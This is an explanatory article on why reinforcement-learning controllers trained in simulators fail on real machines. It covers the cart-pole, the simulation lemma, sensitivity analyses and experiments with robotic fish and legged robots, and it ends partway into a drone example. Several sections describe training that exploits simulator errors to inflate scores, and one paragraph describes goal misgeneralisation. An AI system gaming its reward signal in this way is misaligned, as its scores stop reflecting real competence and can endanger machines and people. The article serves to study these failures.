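# When controllers trained in simulation fail on real-world data

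## What does a controller learn from a simulator, and what changes when it meets real data?

A controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and sends the machine commands many times a second. Engineers traditionally worked out the rules inside such programs themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the rules by trial and error. It tries commands, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to issue commands with good results more often. This takes many attempts, and the early ones go badly, so engineers usually train the program in a simulator, a computational model that predicts how the machine and its sensors would respond. They then install the finished rules on the real machine. This step is called sim-to-real transfer, or "zero-shot" transfer if no further training follows.

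Controllers trained in simulation often work on real robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites four-legged robots that cross difficult ground and racing drones that beat human champions. It also warns that a controller with excellent results in simulation can endanger the robot and people nearby, because those results may depend on errors in the simulator.

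### One cart and one pole

The usual teaching example is a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) used a learned controller on a real cart of this type at North Carolina State University. Their settings provide concrete examples of reinforcement learning terms.

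The state is the full description of the machine at one instant. For the cart, this is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An observation is the sensors' reading of the state, and it may be noisy, late or incomplete. The action is the command, here a voltage between −10 and +10 volts that drives the cart's motor for a hundredth of a second. After each action the program receives a reward, a number computed by a formula the designers write to express what they want. For balancing, Xu and Tran gave a reward of 1 for every step on which the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the track's centre and the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) of upright, and 0 otherwise.

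The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Xu and Tran used a small neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the program draws a voltage at random. During training, this randomness makes the program try commands it would otherwise never discover. On the real cart, they applied the mean instead. An episode is one attempt, from a nearly upright start to a fall or the end of 20 seconds. Between episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the voltages that preceded high totals more likely.

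These totals are weighted sums, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so near rewards count for more than distant ones. Xu and Tran set γ to 0.99. At a hundred steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead for less than 1 per cent. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total, or expected return.

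### Why practise on a model, and where the model comes from

Xu and Tran stopped training the balancing policy when it kept the pole up for the full 20 seconds in 95 per cent of 5,000 episodes. On the real cart, those 5,000 episodes would take more than a day of continuous running, and somebody would have to stand the pole up after each fall. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics "data hungry" and say it offers no intrinsic guarantee about how the machine will behave. Liu points out in the lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* that real trials are also expensive and sometimes unsafe, and that they can damage the hardware. A simulator runs faster than real time, resets itself after every fall and can train many copies of the machine at once.

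A theoretical model derives its predictions from physical principles. Xu and Tran modelled their cart with Lagrangian mechanics, which obtains equations of motion from kinetic and potential energy, and added the electrical behaviour of the motor. The equations give the accelerations of the cart and pole for the current state and voltage, and a numerical routine uses them to advance the state a hundredth of a second at a time.

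Every such derivation leaves something out. Gymnasium's standard *Cart Pole* simulation has a frictionless track and allows only two commands, a push of fixed force to the left or to the right. In an earlier study, *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) wrote a simplified model of their own cart alongside the detailed one. They dropped the damping and part of the rotational energy, and replaced the remaining nonlinear relations with linear approximations that hold near the upright position. Without damping, an uncontrolled simulated pole rotates forever instead of eventually hanging still as a real one does.

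Theory supplies the form of the equations but seldom all the numbers in them. The detailed cart model has thirteen physical constants. Xu and Tran estimated the two damping coefficients from experiments and took a motor constant from the manufacturer, so even a simulator "from first principles" contains some measurement. System identification extends this practice to a whole set of parameters. In the version that Liu gives, engineers record states x and commands u on the real machine, let the simulator predict each next state, and choose the parameters e that make the squared errors smallest:

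ê = argminₑ Σₜ ‖ x_real(t+1) − f_sim(x_real(t), u(t), e) ‖²

Here f_sim is the simulator's rule for computing the next state. The fit can correct a wrong mass or friction coefficient, but it cannot add a mechanism missing from the equations. If the model treats the pole as perfectly rigid, no choice of parameters will make it bend. Even when the fit is good, the fitted parameters may be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on machines that learn to act in the physical world, notes that different combinations of motor strength, payload and gain can produce nearly identical motions, and that slow movements reveal little about how quickly a motor responds.

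Empirical data are measurements from the real machine, which Schoellig and colleagues write as tables of recorded inputs, states and sensor outputs, with one column for each time step. The measurements reflect every effect in the machine, including those nobody has thought to model, and a policy can learn from them without a simulator. But they cover only the commands that somebody gave. If a careful operator never applied full voltage while the pole was leaning, the data cannot show what full voltage would have done. A simulator can predict the result of any command in any state, though the prediction may be wrong. This makes simulators useful for methods that improve by trying untested commands, but also risky, because a method may learn from the wrong predictions.

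### The reality gap and the performance gap

Robotics researchers describe the simulator and the real machine in the same mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the controller receives sensor readings in place of the state itself. Aljalbout and colleagues define the process as a list of seven items:

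M = (S, A, T, R, Z, O, γ)

S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. The transition model T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function. Z is the set of possible observations, and the observation model O gives the probability O(z | s) of reading z when the machine is in state s. The last item is the discount factor. Since one reading may leave the state uncertain, the policy π acts on a belief, a probability distribution over states that the controller updates from its past readings and commands. If the sensors report the state exactly, the controller needs no belief and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which is how Xu and Tran model their cart.

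In the simplest case the simulated process and the real one share their states, actions and rewards and differ in T and O. The reality gap measures this difference, with one term for the dynamics and one for perception:

G_dyn = E_real [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E_real [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and E_real is an average over the situations that occur on the real machine. The formula compares the next states and sensor readings of the simulator and the machine when both start in the same state and receive the same command.

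Neither formula contains a score. The performance gap, by contrast, concerns the results of one particular policy. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), then

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap, because feedback corrects many errors and others do not affect the task. When Xu and Tran ranked the constants in their 2025 model by influence on the cart under control, the damping at the pole's hinge came last or next to last, so a simulator could get it considerably wrong with little effect on performance. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore hold that an exact replica of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. They state the aim of transfer as making G_perf small. This is not quite right, because a policy that drops the pole immediately in both simulation and reality has a performance gap of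 zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the policy's score.

A good simulator that produces a bad result is more worrying than the reverse, and Xu and Tran's experiments with a real cart come close to an example. Their balancing policy went from the simulator to the hardware without further training and kept the pole up even when they tapped it. They then trained a second policy on the same equations to swing the pole up from its hanging position. It succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within two hundredths of a second. The cart slipped as it changed direction, a plastic wheel broke, and Xu and Tran stopped the run after about two seconds. When they later added moderate random noise to the simulated states and commands, the same violent switching appeared in the simulator.

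This can happen because training pushes a policy towards whatever scores best in the simulator. The simulated cart had no wheel to break, so switching between extreme voltages lowered the score by almost nothing. If a simulator is accurate nearly everywhere but wrong in one small set of situations where the error raises the score, successful training will tend to lead the policy there, and an average over many situations can hide the error.

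The two policies differed in training algorithm and reward as well as in task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task. Swinging up also takes the cart through speeds and angles that balancing never reaches, and the equations may be less accurate there. The reality gap is defined as an average over the states and actions that occur on the real machine, which depend on the policy driving it. One simulator can therefore have a small reality gap for balancing and a larger one for swinging up.

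The performance gap also depends on the scoring. Suppose a balancing policy lasts the full 20 seconds in simulation but only five seconds on the real cart. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, the returns are 2,000 and 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are 100 and 99.3, so the difference looks negligible even though the controller failed on the real cart.

### Distributional shift in a closed loop

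Distributional shift is the broader machine learning term for a change from a model's training conditions. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) says it occurs when the data in use come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Sometimes only the inputs change, as when a delivery drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. In other cases the underlying process changes. As a drone's motors wear out, for example, the same command no longer produces the same motion, and a learned model of that motion becomes inaccurate.

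For an image classifier the shift comes from outside. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the next photograph is the same one that would have arrived anyway, and an engineer can measure the damage by collecting a fixed set of night-time pictures and counting the errors. A controller works in a closed loop, where each command changes what the controller observes next. The probability of a whole run τ, as Xu and Tran write it in their 2025 paper (with T here for their transition probability), makes the dependence explicit:

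P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor, ρ₀, is the distribution of starting states. The policy and the machine then each contribute one factor at every step. Replacing T_sim with T_real can change the distribution of all later states, even if the policy and the starting position stay the same. A fixed test set loses much of its value for the same reason, since a different policy would have visited different states. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about robots that learn by copying demonstrations, whose designers evaluate the copied actions on a distribution that "execution can itself change". Sinha and colleagues conclude that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole system in its feedback loop, not only the accuracy of the learned part on independent samples.

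Reinforcement learning in a simulator removes some of the difficulty, because trial and error exposes the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes thousands of times, which copying an expert may never do. However, those consequences are computed by the simulator, and the same mistake may have different consequences on the real machine.

The control loop can compound a small error, because a slightly wrong command leads to a less familiar state, but it can also correct it. In the 2025 study, Xu and Tran ended each training episode once the pole leaned more than about 11.5 degrees, yet on the real cart the policy trained on the detailed model recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. Under distributional shift, a controller can still work, but good training scores are no longer sufficient evidence that it will.

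A controller that fails on new data may have lost its competence, as when a policy that balanced a simulated pole lets the real one fall, or it may still be competent but pursue the wrong goal. For example, if every training episode rewarded balancing the pole at the middle of the track, the policy could skilfully steer the cart to the middle even when its operators wanted it at one end. Researchers call this error goal misgeneralisation and treat it as a problem of alignment, not of capability.

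## How does a small modelling error make a controller fail?

A simulator can differ from the real machine in its equations, their parameter values, the computer's method of solving them, and its models of the sensors and motors. Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue these differences and, for most of them, describe a symptom that engineers can look for on the real robot. The table summarizes the main differences.

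| Source of error | Common assumption in the simulator | Symptom on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted physics | Perfectly rigid parts and ideal joints | Unexpected motion when parts bend, vibrate or have play |
| Wrong parameters | Correct values for mass, inertia and friction | Overshoot or undershoot |
| Contact and friction | Contact at single points, simplified friction | Grasped objects slip, or the grasp becomes unstable |
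| Numerical integration | Short steps add up to continuous motion | Performance degrades over long tasks |
| Sensor noise | Random errors with a fixed spread | Failure when the noise varies with the state or persists between readings |
| Actuator limits | The motor delivers any commanded torque at once | Jerky, late or unstable movement, especially at speed |
| Delay | Signals arrive immediately | Freezing, slowdown or jerky motion |
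| Battery | Constant supply voltage | Too little torque, especially in hard acceleration |
| Wear and heat | The machine never changes | Performance drifts and new vibrations appear |

Friction often causes trouble. According to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, simulators tend to underestimate it, so the resulting commands may be too weak to get the robot moving. Errors in other parameters can make the motion unstable, which is more dangerous for the robot and for people near it. Friction can also differ between two places that look identical to the controller. In an example from *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025), a walking robot observes the same state on snow as on dry ground, but the same command leads to a different next state.

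Fitting the simulator to measurements can leave such mistakes hidden, because a fitted parameter can compensate for physics that the model leaves out. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish at ETH Zurich that swims by bending a flexible tail with a single motor. Their simulator computes the force of the water from the fish's current velocity and does not track the wake, whereas a real fin produces thrust by shedding vortices. When they fitted the water model to recorded swimming, the fin's rotational drag and lift coefficients were about twenty times as large as the head's, which compensated for the missing vortices. In early attempts, some combinations of coefficients and body mass made the simulated fish swim backwards under a forward stroke.

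Coefficients of this kind can reproduce the recorded motions and still be wrong for other motions. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) warns that parameters fitted in one simulator may also be wrong in another, because simulators solve the equations differently.

The solution method can introduce errors even when the equations are right. The simplest method, Euler integration, holds velocity and acceleration constant during each step. A frictionless pendulum making small swings at an angular frequency of 5 radians per second completes a little under one swing a second. If it is simulated at a hundred steps per second, Euler integration adds 0.25 per cent to its energy at every step, or 28 per cent in one second. A policy trained to swing this simulated pendulum up would get part of the energy from the integration error.

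Contact is harder to compute because forces change abruptly when two bodies touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew away, so the benchmark recorded a failure even though the policy had placed the can correctly. Other contact errors help the policy. Some simulators soften contacts to make them easier to compute, and *Physical AI* notes that a tightly fitting part may then slide into place where the real part would jam.

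A parameter in a motor model can be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Maloney and colleagues trained a controller for a robotic fish in simulation with a nearly ideal motor, and fitted a model to the real motor only after the pool trials. The position gain, which sets how hard the motor corrects an error in its angle, was 800 in the simulator and 5.41 in the fitted model. The real motor also lagged by about 14 milliseconds, a delay missing from the simulator. Even so, the controller ran on the real fish without further training and brought it within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials.

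### A worked example with one gain

How much damage an error does depends partly on the policy, and a system whose state is a single number is enough to show why. Let x be the distance from a target and u the command, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + b·u(t)

Without a command, x grows by 20 per cent at each step, much as a pole falls faster the further it leans. The number b is the strength of the motor. The controller applies u(t) = −k·x(t), so training has only the gain k to choose. Substituting the command into the equation gives

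x(t+1) = (1.2 − b·k)·x(t)

The distance shrinks whenever the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means that b·k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2.

In the simulator, b = 1 and there is no delay. With k = 1.2, the factor is zero, so x reaches the target in one step. With k = 0.7, the factor is 0.5, so x halves at each step. If the reward is −x² and x starts at 1, the total penalty is 1 for k = 1.2 and 1.33 for k = 0.7, so training leads to k = 1.2.

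Suppose the real motor is twice as strong, so b = 2. With k = 1.2, the factor becomes 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. The controller overshoots the target, and each overshoot is 20 per cent larger than the last. After ten steps, x is about six times its starting value. With k = 0.7, the factor is −0.2, and x approaches the target faster than it did in the simulator. Doubling b is a large error, but k = 1.2 fails once b exceeds 1.83, whereas k = 0.7 works until b reaches 3.14.

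The lower gain is safer against some errors, but the higher gain is safer if the real motor is much weaker than the simulated one. A controller with k = 0.7 fails once b drops below 0.29, while one with k = 1.2 still works at b = 0.17.

A delay causes a different kind of instability. Suppose that b really is 1 but the controller receives each reading one step late. The equation becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − k·x(t−1)

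When the controller acts on a reading that is one step old, the position follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − kxₜ₋₁, where k is the gain. The solutions are combinations of powers zᵗ, where z solves z² − 1.2z + k = 0. They die out only if both values of z are smaller than 1 in magnitude, which requires k to be between 0.2 and 1. A gain of 0.7 therefore brings x to the target, but a gain of 1.2 does not. If x starts at 1 and the controller has no reading at the first step, k = 1.2 produces the sequence 1, 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26, 2.26. The swings grow because each command responds to where x was one step earlier, so the controller keeps pushing in the same direction after x has crossed the target.

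Errors can also combine. With both the delay and the stronger motor, stability requires b·k to lie between 0.2 and 1. For k = 0.7 and b = 2 the product is 1.4, so the controller is unstable, even though the same gain is stable with either error alone. Testing the errors one at a time would miss this failure.

Sensor noise also causes more error at the higher gain, even if everything else in the simulator is correct. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, x keeps fluctuating around the target with a standard deviation of 1.2σ when k = 1.2 and about 0.8σ when k = 0.7.

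No choice of gain can overcome an actuator limit. Suppose that b = 1 but the real motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. At x = 5, the natural growth of 20 per cent adds exactly 1 per step, which is the most the motor can remove. If x starts at 4.9, it slowly returns to the target, but if it starts at 5.1, it grows without bound whatever the controller does. In a simulator without the limit, k = 1.2 would return x to the target in a single step from either start.

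The fragile gain results from both the simulator's error and the reward, which penalises distance but not effort. With an added penalty of about 1.8u², training in the same faulty simulator would have produced k = 0.7.

### How much can a small error cost?

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a general limit. It compares the results of one policy in two systems, here the simulator and the machine. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both. The transition probabilities may differ, but in every state the total variation distance between the two distributions of the next state is at most δ. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event, so δ = 0.01 means that the simulator is never wrong by more than one percentage point about what happens next. If V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s, then

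| V_real(s) − V_sim(s) | ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

Xu and Tran used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 for their cart, which makes the highest possible return 1/(1−γ) = 100. With a modelling error of δ = 0.001, the simulated return can be wrong by up to 9.9. With δ = 0.01, it can be wrong by up to 99, almost as much as the highest return.

The proof takes a few lines. Let D be the largest difference between the real and simulated values of any state. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The rewards are equal, so any difference must come from the next state, and it can arise in two ways:

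- The simulator and the machine may move to different states. This affects at most a share δ of the probability, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so it contributes at most γδ/(1−γ).
- They may move to the same state, whose real and simulated values differ by at most D. This contributes at most γD.

Together these give D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. The denominator is squared because a wrong step can happen at any time and can spoil all later rewards.

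Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this argument counts too much. It adds a fresh error of δ at every step, including for runs that have already gone wrong, and over a long period the errors can add up to more than the whole probability. They instead track the probability that the two systems still share, which after t steps is at least (1−δ)ᵗ. The resulting bound is

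1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

This bound allows an error of 9.0 for δ = 0.001 and 49.7 for δ = 0.01. No general bound can be lower, because one simple case reaches it exactly. In that case, a simulated robot walks forever and earns a reward of 1 per step, while the real robot falls with probability δ at each step and never gets up. With δ = 0.01, the simulated return is 100 and the real return is about 50.

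Most modelling errors do less damage than this, because feedback corrects many deviations within a few steps, whereas a fall is permanent. The lemma also requires the error to stay below δ in every state, although errors in states that the policy never reaches do not affect its performance. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with a constant twice as large. For a controller in use, these bounds are better treated as a warning about long tasks than as a prediction of how much damage an error will do.

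The lemma is of little use for a deterministic simulator such as the one for Xu and Tran's cart. Such a simulator predicts exactly one next state. If the real cart stops anywhere else, whether a thousandth of a millimetre away or at the other end of the track, the two outcomes do not overlap, and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two exact predictions it is simply the distance between them. Let Δ be the largest such error in one step. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, taking the smaller of the values for the simulator and the machine. After n steps the prediction error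 is at most

Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Feedback can keep the error bounded by lowering K, as the scalar example shows. If the commands are fixed in advance, K is 1.2, and an error of Δ per step can grow to 26Δ in ten steps. With feedback at k = 0.7 and b = 1, K is 0.5, and the error never exceeds 2Δ.

The corresponding bound on the return also depends on how sharply the reward changes with the state. If a change of one unit in the state changes the reward by at most K_R, then

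| V_real(s) − V_sim(s) | ≤ γ·K_R·Δ / ((1−γ)(1−γK))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, K = 0.5 and K_R = 1, a one-step error of 0.001 can change the return by at most 0.2 out of 100. The formula holds only when γK is less than 1, so here it gives no guarantee once K exceeds about 1.01.

Real machines can also break the smoothness assumption. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that value can change very sharply at the boundary between stability and instability. For example, a slight push to a robot's leg may determine whether it falls and loses all its later rewards. The scalar system with the limited motor has such a boundary at x = 5, and near it an error much too small to notice elsewhere can determine whether the system recovers or fails.

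### Why training finds the errors

These bounds apply to a policy chosen without regard to the simulator's errors. Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the best simulated score, so it may reject a good policy that the simulator scores too low and keep a worse one that the simulator scores too high. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can therefore fall short of the best policy for the machine by up to twice their bound.

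The selection also makes simulated scores too optimistic on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimisation bias. They treat the unknown physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, as random draws from a distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with adjustable weights θ under parameters ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over n simulators drawn from that distribution. The bias is the expected best score in the drawn simulators minus the best expected score over the whole distribution, and it is never negative:

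E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

Suppose one policy is truly best over the whole distribution of simulators. In any set of simulators drawn from it, the top score is at least as high as this policy's score, and usually higher because some other policy happens to suit those simulators better. The top score averaged over all possible draws is therefore at least as high as the best policy's average score. Similarly, the candidate with the highest mark in an examination was probably somewhat lucky, and on average will do less well in a second one.

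The bias can be calculated exactly for the scalar system. Suppose the real b is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and an engineer trains on one simulator with b drawn independently from the same two values. Training finds k = 1.2 if the simulator has b = 1, and k = 0.6 if it has b = 2. Each gain reaches the target in one step in its own simulator, so the simulated penalty is always 1. No single gain can do this for both values of b. The best compromise, a gain of about 0.75, has an average penalty of about 1.18, so the bias is about 0.18.

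The gains that training produces do worse than the compromise, because half the time the simulator does not match the machine. In those cases, the gain of 0.6 has a penalty of 1.56 on the weaker motor, and the gain of 1.2 makes x grow without limit on the stronger one.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters prove that as more simulators are drawn, the expected best simulated score falls and so does the bias, which is one argument for randomised training. The inequality holds only on average, so an individual policy can still do better on the machine than in simulation, as k = 0.7 did when b was 2. It also assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator omits the same mechanism, drawing more of them will not reveal it.

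Random errors are enough to produce this bias. A single fixed simulator adds another problem because its errors are the same in every episode, so the policy can gradually learn to use the ones that raise its score. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Training changes which states the policy visits, so an error that was too rare to matter at the start can dominate the score by the end.

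A training algorithm can "exploit" a simulator's errors without any intention to cheat, because it responds to a high score in the same way whether correct physics or a software fault produced it. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* traces the idea of exploitation to Koos and colleagues, who suggested in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator reproduces badly.

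In Maloney and colleagues' water model for the robotic fish, thrust is proportional to the square of the tail's speed, and that speed is proportional to the stroke's amplitude times its frequency. A wide, slow stroke and a tiny, fast flutter can therefore produce the same simulated thrust. When the policy controlled the motor directly, training converged on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed did not prevent this, because a smaller amplitude at a higher frequency gives the same speed.

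The water model was fitted to recordings that contained little motion like the flutter. In those recordings, 92 per cent of the power in the tail's velocity signal was at frequencies below 4 hertz, compared with 44 per cent for the fluttering policy. Maloney and colleagues never ran that policy on the real fish, so its failure there is only expected.

The policy that did swim in the pool could only adjust a rhythmic stroke whose frequency was capped. In simulation, 97 per cent of its velocity power was below 4 hertz. Maloney and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to this restriction, which would explain why such a poor motor model did so little harm. Their evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because they did not test the restricted and unrestricted policies side by side. On the real fish, only 62 per cent of the velocity power was below 4 hertz, partly because they had set the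 cap 1.5 times too high.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured exploitation in a different kind of simulator, a neural network trained on recorded motion to predict a robot's next state. Singh fitted networks to 10,000 time steps of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, walking without a fall, and then trained walking policies inside those networks. At most 0.2 per cent of episodes in the networks ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics model of the robot.

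The recording contained no falls for the networks to learn from, and training had led the policies far from the recorded motions. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of a policy known to walk. Singh used no real robot, so the evidence that the policies exploited one model comes only from another model.

A simulator that predicts more accurately can still produce controllers that fail. Singh took a published learned simulator that had produced walking policies and trained 18 copies of it further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed the walking test. The proportion may differ for other simulators, since all the copies came from one, but the likely reason is general. The accuracy test used recordings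 of a competent robot, while a policy in training also reaches states that competent robots avoid.

Dann and colleagues therefore propose judging a simulator by the largest difference between simulated and real return that any policy can produce, rather than by its average accuracy. Measuring this directly would mean running every candidate policy on the real machine. They instead train an adversary, a second policy whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step, and collect new real data where it finds the largest errors.

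## What do side-by-side tests in simulation and reality show?

Running the same policy in its simulator and on the real machine measures the performance gap between the two. Finding the cause is harder, because it means changing one part of the simulator and keeping everything else the same.

### One cart, two simulators

Xu and Tran (2025) trained one balancing controller on a detailed model of their laboratory cart and another on a simplified linear model. The two controllers had the same reward, network (two hidden layers, of 36 and 10 neurons) and training algorithm, and both learned to balance the simulated pole.

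Two of the linear model's simplifications change the simulated motion considerably. With the constants Xu and Tran list, leaving out friction on the cart removes about 40 per cent of its total drag; the rest comes from the motor's electrical braking. Leaving out the pole's rotational energy makes a simulated pole on a stationary cart topple about 15 per cent faster than in the detailed model.

Neither error was obvious in simulation. When Xu and Tran ran the linear-model controller on the detailed simulator, the cart and pole moved much as before, except that the cart now swung slightly more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the track. That counted as a failure under the training reward, so there was already a warning sign in simulation alone.

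Xu and Tran then recorded five runs of each controller on the real cart, slowly raising the pole to upright at the start of each. They did not disturb the linear-model controller, but it still failed in three of its five runs:

- In run 1, the pole fell within 5 seconds.
- In run 2, the cart left the track after about 4 seconds.
- In runs 3 and 4, the pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly.
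- In run 5, the pole looked steady for 15 seconds. The cart then drifted further and further from the centre and ran off the track after almost 30 seconds.

Run 5 would have passed a 15-second test. The controller trained on the detailed model kept the pole up, even after taps of about 14 degrees. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, although the physics is the same in both directions. Xu and Tran attribute this to the network's lack of built-in symmetry.

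If the two controllers were equally reliable, all three failures in the ten runs would occur with the linear-model controller about one time in twelve. The shaking in its other two runs makes chance a less likely explanation, but five runs per controller are too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Was the missing friction to blame?

To explain the failures, Xu and Tran ranked twelve physical constants in the detailed model by their calculated effect on the motion of the cart and pole under each controller. Friction on the cart ranked 5th under the controller that failed and 9th under the one that worked. The other two constants that the linear model had dropped, damping at the pole's hinge and the inertia of the motor, ranked 10th or lower under both.

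In their analysis, Xu and Tran infer that the missing cart friction "may be one of the main reasons" for the failures, but in their conclusion they treat it as the cause. The ranking supports only the more cautious claim, because it orders the constants within one system and does not compare the size of an effect between two systems. It also cannot include the pole's missing rotational energy, because omitting that energy changes the form of the equations, not the value of a constant. Xu and Tran did not run the direct test, which would be to put cart friction back into the linear model, retrain the controller and run it on the real cart.

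A high sensitivity rank is a problem only when the constant's value is uncertain. The length of the pole ranked 1st under the successful controller and 6th under the other, but it is easy to measure accurately. The motor constant, which determines how much voltage the turning motor generates against its supply, ranked 2nd under the controller that failed. It may be a problem because Xu and Tran took its value from the manufacturer.

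They also compared how many starting states each controller could handle in simulation. A start counted as stable if the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre throughout a 40-second run and the pole stayed within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of upright for the whole of the last second. They tried 80,979 starts with three pairings of controller and simulator.

| Controller trained on | Simulator used in the test | Stable starts |
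|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 (33%) |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 16,318 (20%) |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 (57%) |

The linear-model controller lost more than a third of its stable starts when it was moved to the detailed simulator. But it was already weaker in its own simulator, where 33 per cent of its starts were stable, against 57 per cent for the other controller. The linear model may have caused this too, or the training may have. Xu and Tran tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for the two models and report one trained controller of each kind. Reinforcement learning involves enough randomness that a second training run could have produced a better or worse controller.

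The percentages are also not the chances of success from a random start. Xu and Tran began with 5,000 starts spread over a wide range, then sampled more at increasing distances around those that had succeeded. This is a sensible way to find the outer limits of stability, but it makes the percentages depend on where the early successes were.

### Legged robots

The same simplification can be harmless in one task and ruin performance in another. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the four-legged Unitree Go1 robot on a model that treats the body as one rigid block and the legs as massless. They then continued training on a full model of the robot and compared the policies from before and after this step.

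Both policies kept the real robot on its feet at a trot. With a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the typical speed error was 0.53 metres per second for the simplified-model policy and 0.28 for the full-model one. The simplified-model policy completed a backflip in its own simulator, but when it was run on the real robot, the robot rotated too little and landed on its back. The full-model policy succeeded at the backflip in nine of ten consecutive trials.

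Kang and colleagues attribute the failed flip to the missing leg mass. A robot that stretches out its legs in the air turns more slowly, as spinning skaters do when they open their arms, but massless legs do not have this effect. The full-model policy had also trained for longer, with motor delays and random variation in friction and motor strength, so leg mass was not the only difference. Still, the robot rotated too little, as it would if leg mass were missing from the model, which makes this diagnosis more convincing than one based on a sensitivity ranking.

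Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They recorded the movements of a single motor as it swung a metal bar on a table, and fitted a motor model to them. They then trained two walking policies for a small legged robot, one with the simulator's default motor model and one with the fitted model.

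Each policy made ten runs on the real robot. The default-model policy travelled 1.12 metres on average and turned 109 degrees away from its original heading. The fitted-model policy travelled 1.64 metres and turned 27 degrees. The results varied little from run to run, so the difference between these two policies is clear. It is less clear how much of that difference would remain if the policies were retrained, and Kovalev and colleagues say that isolating the motor model's contribution would take broader training comparisons.

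### An octorotor in the wind

The difference between simulation and reality can come from something other than the physics. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, tested a learned policy that helps an octorotor, a drone with eight propellers, hold its course in wind. A conventional controller steers the drone towards each waypoint, and every half second the policy can adjust the requested velocity by up to 1 metre per second along each of two horizontal axes.

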